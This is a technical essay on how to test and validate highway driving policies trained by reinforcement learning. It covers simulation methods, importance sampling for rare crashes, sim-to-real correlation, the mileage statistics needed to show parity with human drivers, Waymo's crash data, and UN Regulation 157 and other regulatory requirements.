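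Testing both policies on the same scenes makes a difference in crashes easier to detect. Suppose that in 10,000 scenes both policies crash in 12, only the reduced-state policy crashes in 30, and only the full-state policy crashes in 10. The difference is 20 crashes, with a standard error of $\sqrt{30+10}$, or about 6.3, because the 12 shared crashes cancel out. If the policies had crashed 42 and 22 times on separate random sets of scenes, the standard error would be $\sqrt{42+22}$, or 8.

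A third policy, given the reduced state and a short memory of past observations, helps explain the result. If it drives as well as the full-state policy, the past observations contained useful information missing from the latest one. Mysore found that in the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, adding past observations fully recovered the performance lost to hidden information.

An added input can improve a model's score even if it contains no new information. Arbabi, Dixit and colleagues (2020), in *Lane-Change Initiation and Planning Approach for Highly Automated Driving on Freeways*, trained a model to predict when human drivers change lanes. Its accuracy never passed 67 percent until they added time to collision and a measure of drivers' frustration behind a slow car, and removed some lane changes from the data. But the model already had the distances and relative speeds needed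 to calculate time to collision, so at least part of the gain came from putting the same information in a more convenient form or from cleaning the data.

Matching the full-state policy also does not prove that a reduced-state policy is safe. Hoel and colleagues' truck policy received the speed of every nearby vehicle and still hit a stopped car, so a reduced-state policy could match it by making the same mistake.

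### Recorded cars and reacting cars

The simplest way to test a policy in realistic traffic is log replay, in which the policy drives one car, the ego vehicle, while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. Arbabi and colleagues used this method to compare their simulated car's lane change with the human driver's. Log replay works as long as the ego vehicle stays close to the path and speed of the car it replaces.

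Suppose that in a log replay test, the recorded driver held 30 m/s with another car 20 m behind at the same speed. If the policy brakes gently at 2 m/s², the replayed car behind hits it after about 4.5 seconds, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. Log replay can also make a policy look too good. If another driver slowed to let the recorded driver merge, the same gap opens for the policy, even if its approach would have made a real driver close it. These errors grow with time. A policy that drives 2 m/s slower than the recorded driver is 10 m behind the recorded position after five seconds.

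Newer tests partly correct for this. KE:SAI describes NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives that simulates a planned path for a few seconds without letting the policy replan. A later version also tests the policy from positions, headings and speeds that differ from the recording, and gives more weight to those the policy is likely to reach. AlpaSim, the basis of a public challenge in 2026, runs a full closed loop in which each action changes the next camera image. Policies must plan ten times a second within a fixed memory limit. A reduced-state policy could enter only with software that extracts its inputs from images, so its score would reflect some of the perception errors it would face in a car.

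Even when a test is closed-loop for the ego vehicle, other cars may not react to it, or may react unrealistically. Engineers should therefore repeat the test with several driver models, including some not used in training. For example, they could vary the reaction time of the driver behind. In the earlier example of a policy that brakes hard for a harmless car, the driver 10 m behind hits the policy's car only if they take more than about 1.2 seconds to react. Testing reaction times from 0 to 2 seconds would expose a policy that relies on instant reactions.

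Designers can also take the variation from real drivers. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) simulated 150 aggressive, normal and conservative drivers and compared their following distances, in seconds, with those in NGSIM. *Purpose in the Machine* (2023) varied car-following and lane-changing models together, because one can alter the effect of the other.

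No single simulator is good enough to serve as the reference. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compared SUMO with simulators that learn from recorded traffic. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, SUMO scored 0.653 over eight seconds and the best learned simulator, SMART, scored 0.751. Over 60 seconds, the collision rate was 0.47 percent for SUMO, 0.35 percent for SMART and 25 percent for another learned simulator, TrafficBots. SUMO cannot reproduce drivers who inch forward in a queue to signal that they want to go. In one SMART run, cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic and caused several collisions.

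A policy that does well with all of these driver models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. It may crash often with only one model, which an average over all of them would hide. Engineers then need to check whether that model behaves like a real driver before they attribute the crashes to the policy.

### Making rare crashes common enough to count

Ordinary simulation is very inefficient for measuring a low crash rate. If engineers draw $n$ scenarios $X_1, \dots, X_n$ at random from natural traffic, they estimate the crash rate as the share that end in a crash:

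$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i)$$

Here $I(X_i)$ is 1 if scenario $X_i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a leader brakes very hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. Engineers need about 10 million encounters to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent of that rate.

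Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and corrects for it afterwards. If a scenario has probability $p(X)$ in natural traffic and $q(X)$ in the test, each crash counts with the weight $p/q$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i)\,\frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}$$

If the leader brakes hard in half of the test encounters, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 encounters, the policy meets about 1,000 hard-braking leaders and crashes about 100 times. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, again 1 in 100,000. The standard error is also about 10 percent, with one five-thousandth as many encounters.

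Choosing which scenarios to make more common is difficult. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, published in 2021, used recorded driving from Michigan to model natural traffic and made dangerous manoeuvres by other cars more frequent. It tested a rule-based driver and one trained by deep reinforcement learning, and estimated their accident rates several orders of magnitude faster than testing in the unmodified traffic model, with the same accuracy.

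In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the cars around the one being tested to create dangerous scenarios. Most moments of driving are uneventful, so they teach these cars almost nothing and add random variation to the learning updates. The method removes those moments from the training data and keeps the critical ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives the example of another driver running a red light. Testing this way was 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as sampling natural traffic.

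This method could underestimate a reduced-state policy's crash rate if the test concentrates on the wrong dangers. Suppose the policy in the example also crashes behind 1 percent of slow cars, and slow cars appear in 1 of every 1,000 natural encounters. That adds 1 in 100,000 to the crash rate, which doubles it. A tester who assumes that any policy can handle a slow car might include one in only 1 of every 100,000 test encounters. In 2,000 encounters, the policy would probably never meet one, and the estimate would miss half of the risk. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this mismatch by adapting the test environment to the vehicle under test. For a reduced-state policy, testers can also use the recorded-traffic audit to find scenarios to add.

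The estimate is also only as accurate as the model of natural traffic. If real lead vehicles brake hard three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the first example is three times the estimate. Yan, Zou and colleagues therefore trained a simulator to match real traffic in both ordinary driving and the frequency of safety-critical events (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023).

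Some recent methods look for dangerous scenarios without estimating a crash rate. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the moment of a collision and works backwards. It uses recorded traffic to estimate a vehicle's normal position and speed, so that the dangerous car starts from a plausible state. A scenario like this can expose a fault in a policy, but engineers also need to know how often the scenario occurs on real roads to calculate the risk.

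### A real car among virtual traffic

Simulation leaves out the real car's delays and brakes. A vehicle-in-the-loop test includes them by running the real car on a closed track while a computer adds virtual traffic to its inputs. If the car brakes too late for a virtual truck, there is no physical collision. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car this way, and Michigan Engineering (2023) includes a picture of a run at Mcity with a person in the driver's seat.

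*Multi-Vehicle Mixed Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving* (Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea at one-eighteenth scale. One real model car shared a three-lane track with 12 virtual cars and four virtual obstacles. The virtual cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with a separate rule for changing lanes. After training only in simulation, the real car hit nearly every obstacle in the run the paper illustrates. After further training on the track, it hit almost none, but it drove slowly and other cars queued behind it.

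The policy received the position and relative speed of up to six nearby cars, so a lack of speed data does not explain the early collisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the real car responded more slowly than the simulated one. A mixed-reality test can reveal such a fault because the virtual traffic stays the same and only the ego vehicle changes. The digital-twin steering experiment described earlier also suggests that errors in the simulated vehicle matter.

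The test cannot show how human drivers would respond, because formulas or learned models still control the other cars. It may also bypass the sensors. If the computer sets the "car ahead" flag directly, the flag is always correct, whereas a real radar might miss a stopped truck. Engineers can add recorded sensor errors to the virtual inputs, or tow a soft dummy car along the track to test the real sensor.

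### Running silently in a human-driven car

A policy can also run in an ordinary car while a human drives, with the computer recording the actions the policy chooses but not carrying them out. This exposes the policy to real sensors, traffic and software delays at little extra risk. This kind of test would have revealed several of the Nashville faults, such as missing target speeds and cars that appeared to be driving in the wrong direction.

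It also allows a better version of the audit. If the car has a radar, engineers can record the gap and closing speed next to the reduced state that the policy received, and learn which dangers the policy's actual inputs, with their sensor errors, fail to distinguish.

Silent running has the same basic weakness as log replay, because the human's actions determine what happens next. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s. The human brakes at 2.5 m/s², but the policy would have kept the car at 30 m/s.

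| After two seconds | Gap | Closing speed | Braking needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the human's braking | 45 m | 5 m/s | 0.28 m/s² |
| With the policy in control | 40 m | 10 m/s | 1.25 m/s² |

In the recording, the policy therefore makes its next decision in a much easier situation than the one it would have created. Counting disagreements is still useful because it identifies moments worth investigating. Engineers can load each moment into a simulator and let the policy continue from there, although the result depends on the simulated drivers again.

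### Whether simulator scores predict real driving

Simulation is of limited use if policies that score better in it do not drive better on the road. Osiński and colleagues found little connection between simulation scores and real driving among their better policies. Buitenweg (2025), in *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, asked whether a second simulator could predict real performance more accurately than the one used for training.

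Buitenweg trained policies in CARLA to steer around a circuit at constant speed from camera images. Each policy then drove in Gym-Duckietown, a simpler simulator that resembles the real test track, and finally controlled a small robot on that track for ten trials. The table compares these policies' success rates in Gym-Duckietown and on the robot. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise together in a straight line.

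| Input to the policy | Number of policies | Correlation | Average difference in success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour images | 8 | 0.80 | 10.6 points |
| Greyscale images | 8 | 0.41 | 14.9 points |
| Images labelled by type of surface | 4 | 0.89 | 1.5 points |

CARLA scores were almost useless for predicting success on the robot. All eight colour policies completed every lap in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot ranged from 0 to 80 percent. A correlation cannot be calculated when every policy has the same score. The same problem would arise in highway testing if every candidate policy finished the simulated test without a crash.

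The correlations for the second simulator are weaker evidence than they look. The highest, 0.89, comes from four policies with ten real trials each. Three of them succeeded five times and the other six times. Removing the best colour policy lowers the correlation for colour images from 0.80 to about 0.53. One greyscale policy, trained in Gym-Duckietown itself, succeeded 84 percent of the time there but only 10 percent of the time on the robot. Buitenweg concludes that the second simulator is useful for early estimates but cannot replace real tests.

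The experiment had no other traffic, and the policies did not control speed. Its most useful lesson for highway policies is that engineers who want to know whether a traffic simulator predicts real driving need results from real cars for several policies of varying quality, with enough trials to tell the policies apart. They can get some of these results on a test track, but a track provides no evidence about how ordinary drivers react.

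### What uncertainty estimates can miss

However many tests a policy passes, it may still meet something new. To detect this, Hoel and colleagues' ten-network policy, described earlier, divides the standard deviation of its ten value estimates for each action by their average:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sigma(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

In familiar traffic, this ratio settled at around 0.01. Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.02, and the policy could choose only actions with a ratio below that. If no action qualified, the truck stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s². With oncoming traffic, which was absent from training, the ratio rose above 0.2.

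The warning depends on the networks' input. In the test with the stopped car, the car was initially 300 m ahead, beyond the truck's 200 m sensor range. For the first four seconds, the uncertainty stayed low and the policy favored keeping the truck's speed constant. With a sensor range of only 50 m, the warning would have come too late, because stopping in time would have required braking at 6.25 m/s², more than the truck's maximum.

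Uncertainty can also be used in training. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019) used NGSIM recordings to train a policy that avoids situations where its predictions are uncertain. This too works only if the predictions are more uncertain in unfamiliar situations.

A reduced state can make unfamiliar situations look familiar, as in the earlier example of the car doing 55 m/s. A policy with the "car ahead" flag will have received "true" millions of times in training, so its networks will give nearly the same estimate of the average value of keeping speed, even when the car ahead has stopped.

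Some methods estimate the spread of possible outcomes instead of the disagreement between networks. In the earlier example, with 2 percent of cars dangerous, keeping speed earns 0.58 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Such a large spread would show the designer that the flag leaves out something important. But the estimate would be 2.9 whether the car ahead is harmless or dangerous, so the policy could not use it to decide when to brake.

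## How much road evidence is enough and what the rules require

Tests in simulators and on tracks can give engineers good reason to reject a policy, but only driving on public roads shows how often it crashes among ordinary drivers. Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Regulators therefore also look at how a vehicle handles particular situations and at the developer's written argument that it is safe. Some of their tests use speeds and distances that a simplified state leaves out.

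### The distance needed to match human drivers

Suppose a policy drives $n$ miles and nobody dies. If its true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

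The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that there were 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026). To show with 95 percent confidence that a policy's death rate is no higher, a developer needs about 272 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 600 miles a day, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 431 million miles. NHTSA estimates a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but the first-quarter rate is usually below the full-year rate.

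*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that automated vehicles would need to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The lower end of that range still holds, because the US traffic death rate is about the same as it was a decade ago.

The upper end applies to policies that are only slightly safer than people. Suppose a policy's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over a distance in which human drivers would have $\mu$ deaths, the policy would have about $0.8\mu$, with an upper bound of roughly $0.8\mu + 1.645\sqrt{0.8\mu}$. That bound falls below $\mu$ only when $\mu$ reaches about 54, which takes 4.9 billion miles. If the policy is 5 percent safer, the distance is about 93 billion miles. Even at these distances, chance would leave the bound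 above $\mu$ about half the time.

These distances apply only if the policy and the roads stay the same. If engineers retrain the policy halfway through, the earlier miles are evidence about a different policy. A policy that drives only on motorways with half the average death rate needs twice the distance. The accelerated tests described earlier need far fewer miles, but their results depend on a model of traffic.

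### What more frequent events add

Developers can get an answer sooner by counting less severe crashes. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its *Safety Impact* gives crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. The table includes three of these rates and the national death rate.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show parity |
|---|---:|---:|
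| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Even the last row requires far more miles than a typical research project drives. The fleet in the 100-car highway test drove 22,752 miles. If it had no injury crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would still be 132 per million miles, about 35 times the human rate in the table.

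The rates also have to count the same thing. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Traffic as a whole has had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one in 100 miles. A developer's records cover only its own cars, so comparing its crash rate with the rate for all traffic would make the policy look twice as dangerous as it is. The rows in the table are not strictly comparable either, because the death rate counts people killed and the other rates count vehicles in crashes.

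A policy with fewer injury crashes can still have more fatal ones. Suppose one policy has 3 injury crashes per million miles, of which 1 in 300 is fatal. Another has 1 injury crash per million miles, but 1 in 30 is fatal because the policy sometimes drives into stationary queues at high speed. The second policy has a third as many injury crashes but more than three times as many fatal ones. A policy that cannot distinguish a stationary queue from a moving one could plausibly have a crash record like the second.

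Hard braking is much more common than injury crashes, but ranking policies by how often they brake hard can put them in the wrong order. A policy that receives only "car ahead within 80 m" could brake hard behind every car, or behind none. The version that never brakes hard would have the better braking record, even though it would be more likely to hit the car ahead.

Overrides by a safety layer are more closely related to danger, but a developer cannot turn them into a crash rate without knowing how often the layer fails. By the rule of $3/n$, showing that a layer fails in at most 1 of 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 necessary overrides without a failure. A policy that needs one override every 10,000 km would have to drive 30 million km to produce them. Engineers can provoke overrides on a test track instead, but only for dangers they have thought of.

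### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly the distance that a death-free record would require. Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result. It has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions cannot include kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

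The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS means automated driving system) notes that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo's figures to June 2026, which use the same methods, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human rate of 3.77. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 percent lower.

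The 82 percent reduction includes a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent, so it explains little of the difference.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than for recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars do not explain the difference.

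Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. This was the smallest significant reduction for any single type of injury crash. Front-to-rear crashes depend most directly on gap and closing speed, but the count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, so the smaller reduction does not show that the system follows other cars badly.

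Averages can also hide conditions in which automated cars do worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a matched comparison in which automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most situations, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk and about twice as many when turning.

Waymo's road record can't count as evidence for a different policy. Its comparison excludes freeways, because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and its cities have little snow. Its system uses far more sensors than a policy with a "car ahead" flag, and its cars can ask a remote human for information in unusual situations. Even Waymo's own total combines data from many software releases.

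Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a very different result for Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without human supervision, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. In simulation and on the Mcity track, it demonstrated 6 of 14 driving skills. Its estimated crash rate was one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. A developer who used Waymo's record to estimate this system's crash rate would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

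### The cut-in test in UN Regulation 157

Regulators can test specific dangers without waiting for them to happen on the road. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The human does not have to supervise but must be available to take over on request. Among other things, the system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed, if the time to collision is greater than

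$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The first term is the time to collision at which constant braking of 6 m/s² just prevents contact, and the second allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes take full effect. The time to collision is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. Multiplying this time to collision by the closing speed gives the gap between the cars.

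| Closing speed | Time-to-collision limit | Equivalent gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

Suppose a car cuts in 20 m ahead. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the vehicle can avoid a collision by braking at 0.7 m/s² after the 0.35-second delay. At 13 m/s, it has to brake at 5.5 m/s², and the formula still requires it to avoid a collision. At 15 m/s, it would have to brake at 7.6 m/s², and the formula no longer requires it to avoid one. A policy that receives only "car ahead", or only the 20 m gap, gets the same input in all three cases.

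Such a policy also could not pass by braking at 6 m/s² for every car that cuts in. The regulation requires the system to restore its following distance without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary, and it defines an imminent collision as one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent. Braking at 6 m/s² is therefore not allowed when 0.7 m/s² would be enough.

The lane-change rules raise the same difficulty. Under normal conditions, the vehicle must not force an approaching car to brake at more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, in order to stay at least one second's travel behind. If the vehicle moves at $v$ and the other car approaches at a closing speed of $\Delta v$, the gap must be at least

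$$d = 0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2 \times 3} + 1.0\,v$$

In the earlier example, the ego vehicle was driving at 30 m/s with a car 60 m behind in the left lane. If that car is travelling at 45 m/s, the required gap is 73.5 m and the lane change is illegal. If it is travelling at 30 m/s, a separate rule requires only 30 m and the lane change is legal. A policy that receives the distance but not that car's speed cannot distinguish these cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks changes to the regulation, lists a 2025 amendment that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching car's speed. Its summaries of amendments up to 2025 mention no change to the cut-in formula.

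A policy without these inputs therefore cannot show compliance by itself. But regulators approve the vehicle type as a whole, so a separate controller could detect the distance to the vehicle ahead, as the regulation requires, and override the policy. Ordinary adaptive cruise control might not be enough. If it brakes at no more than 3 m/s², it needs a gap of about 20 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, including the distance covered during the 0.35-second delay, whereas the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision from 11.8 m. The vehicle would also need emergency braking that responds to the closing speed.

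### Broader rules for driving without supervision

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for another group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China, and has no legal force there until they write it into their own rules.

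Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation.

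Both sets of rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and neither replaces the cut-in formula with another single number. A Japanese official quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety argument and monitoring after sale than on tests with a pass mark. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply the human comparison if they explain their choice. Developers therefore have more freedom to defend a reduced state, but they also have to prove more.

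The rules are also written for software that does not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle. A developer can still train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator and install the finished version. If the policy does badly on the road, engineers have to retrain it elsewhere and release an update.

The EU already regulates fully automated vehicles through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which includes a cut-in scenario and a section on the credibility of simulations. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to document what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and inputs are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test.

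For a driving policy, those conditions include other drivers. A simulator with accurate brakes can support a claim about stopping distance, but a claim about how people respond to a late lane change also requires the manufacturer to have compared its simulated drivers with real ones. In the earlier invented example, hard braking is 30 times as common in recorded traffic as in the simulator, which would give an assessor good reason to reject the simulator's crash rate.

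The 2022 regulation initially covered only vehicles made in small series. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, and ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* explains that the change opens the mass market to cars that park themselves. The change is of little help to a highway policy, because driving on a motorway at 108 km/h is a very different task from parking.

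In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicle types before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. A standing order also requires companies that operate automated vehicles to report crashes to NHTSA, including many minor ones, and Waymo's comparisons use these reports. Such reports can reveal a dangerous policy only after it is on the road. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted an outline of possible chapters to the UN group on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The outline includes safety cases, testing methods and driverless deployment, but it places no duty on manufacturers.

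In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must also take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

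### Arguing that a missing input is harmless

Under the new UN rules, a developer must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The argument covers only the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

Two standards help developers build such an argument. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for a situation. For example, a policy may hit a slow car because it never received the car's speed, even though no component has failed. Developers who follow the standard reduce the risk from conditions they know can trigger such harm and search for others they don't yet know about. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. It calls for independent assessment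 and for measurements after deployment that can show when a claim no longer holds, but it does not set a maximum crash rate.

At low speed, leaving the speed of the car ahead out of a policy's inputs can be quite easy to defend. Suppose a shuttle drives at no more than 15 km/h, responds in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s². It can stop within 5 m, so a policy that receives the gap can treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and stay 5 m back. The missing speed then matters very little, as long as vehicles ahead do not reverse and the brakes perform as assumed. At 108 km/h, the same policy would need a gap of 165 m, which other drivers would soon fill.

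If a vehicle detects no approaching car before a lane change, Regulation 157 requires it to assume the worst case, that a car is just beyond its rearward sensor range. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, it must assume that this car is travelling at 160 km/h. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s therefore needs a rearward sensor range of at least 71 m.

On a highway, the developer would more likely argue that another part of the vehicle uses the missing variable. For a policy that only chooses the speed and gap settings of a cruise control, the argument might look like this:

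| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate controller measures gap and closing speed | Sensor tests with slow, stopped and cutting-in vehicles | It misses a stopped truck |
| It can override every setting the policy chooses | Tests with the highest speed setting in stationary traffic | The car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead |
| The policy never chooses a lane | Inspection of the software's outputs | Another program uses its output to change lanes |
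| The vehicle stays within its stated conditions | Tests with wrong maps, bad weather and lost connections | The policy keeps running outside them |

The second test is not far-fetched, because a speed setting of 59 mph appeared at a standstill during the Nashville trial.

A developer might instead argue that vehicles do not stop suddenly on the chosen roads, as Makantasis and colleagues assume for highways. If the developer records 100,000 miles on those roads without meeting a stopped vehicle, the upper bound on the rate of such encounters is still 30 per million miles. At that rate, a policy that crashed at every encounter, with an injury in every crash, would have eight times the human injury-crash rate. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 800,000 miles without an encounter, and that would leave no allowance for any other kind of crash.

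### How much a supervising driver changes

Driver assistance needs less evidence about the policy because a person shares the driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that control speed and steering while the driver remains responsible and keeps watching the road. The developer has to show that drivers understand the system, stay attentive and can correct its mistakes. A policy that adjusts cruise control settings, as in Nashville, is much closer to this category than to unsupervised driving.

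Supervision is a weak defence against sudden dangers. In the cut-in test with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car can be less than 1.2 seconds from impact, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would brake too late, so the vehicle still needs an automatic system that measures the closing speed. Drivers may also pay less attention as a system does more for them. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticises UN delegates for endorsing a wider range of assisted-driving features in January 2026 and calls the technology risky.

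A supervising driver can hide a poor policy, just as a safety layer can. If the policy alone would crash once every 1,000 miles and the driver prevents all but 1 in 1,000 of those crashes, the car crashes once per million miles. That is below the human injury-crash rate of 3.77 per million miles. Before removing the driver, a developer has to examine each intervention and estimate, usually in simulation, what would have happened without it.
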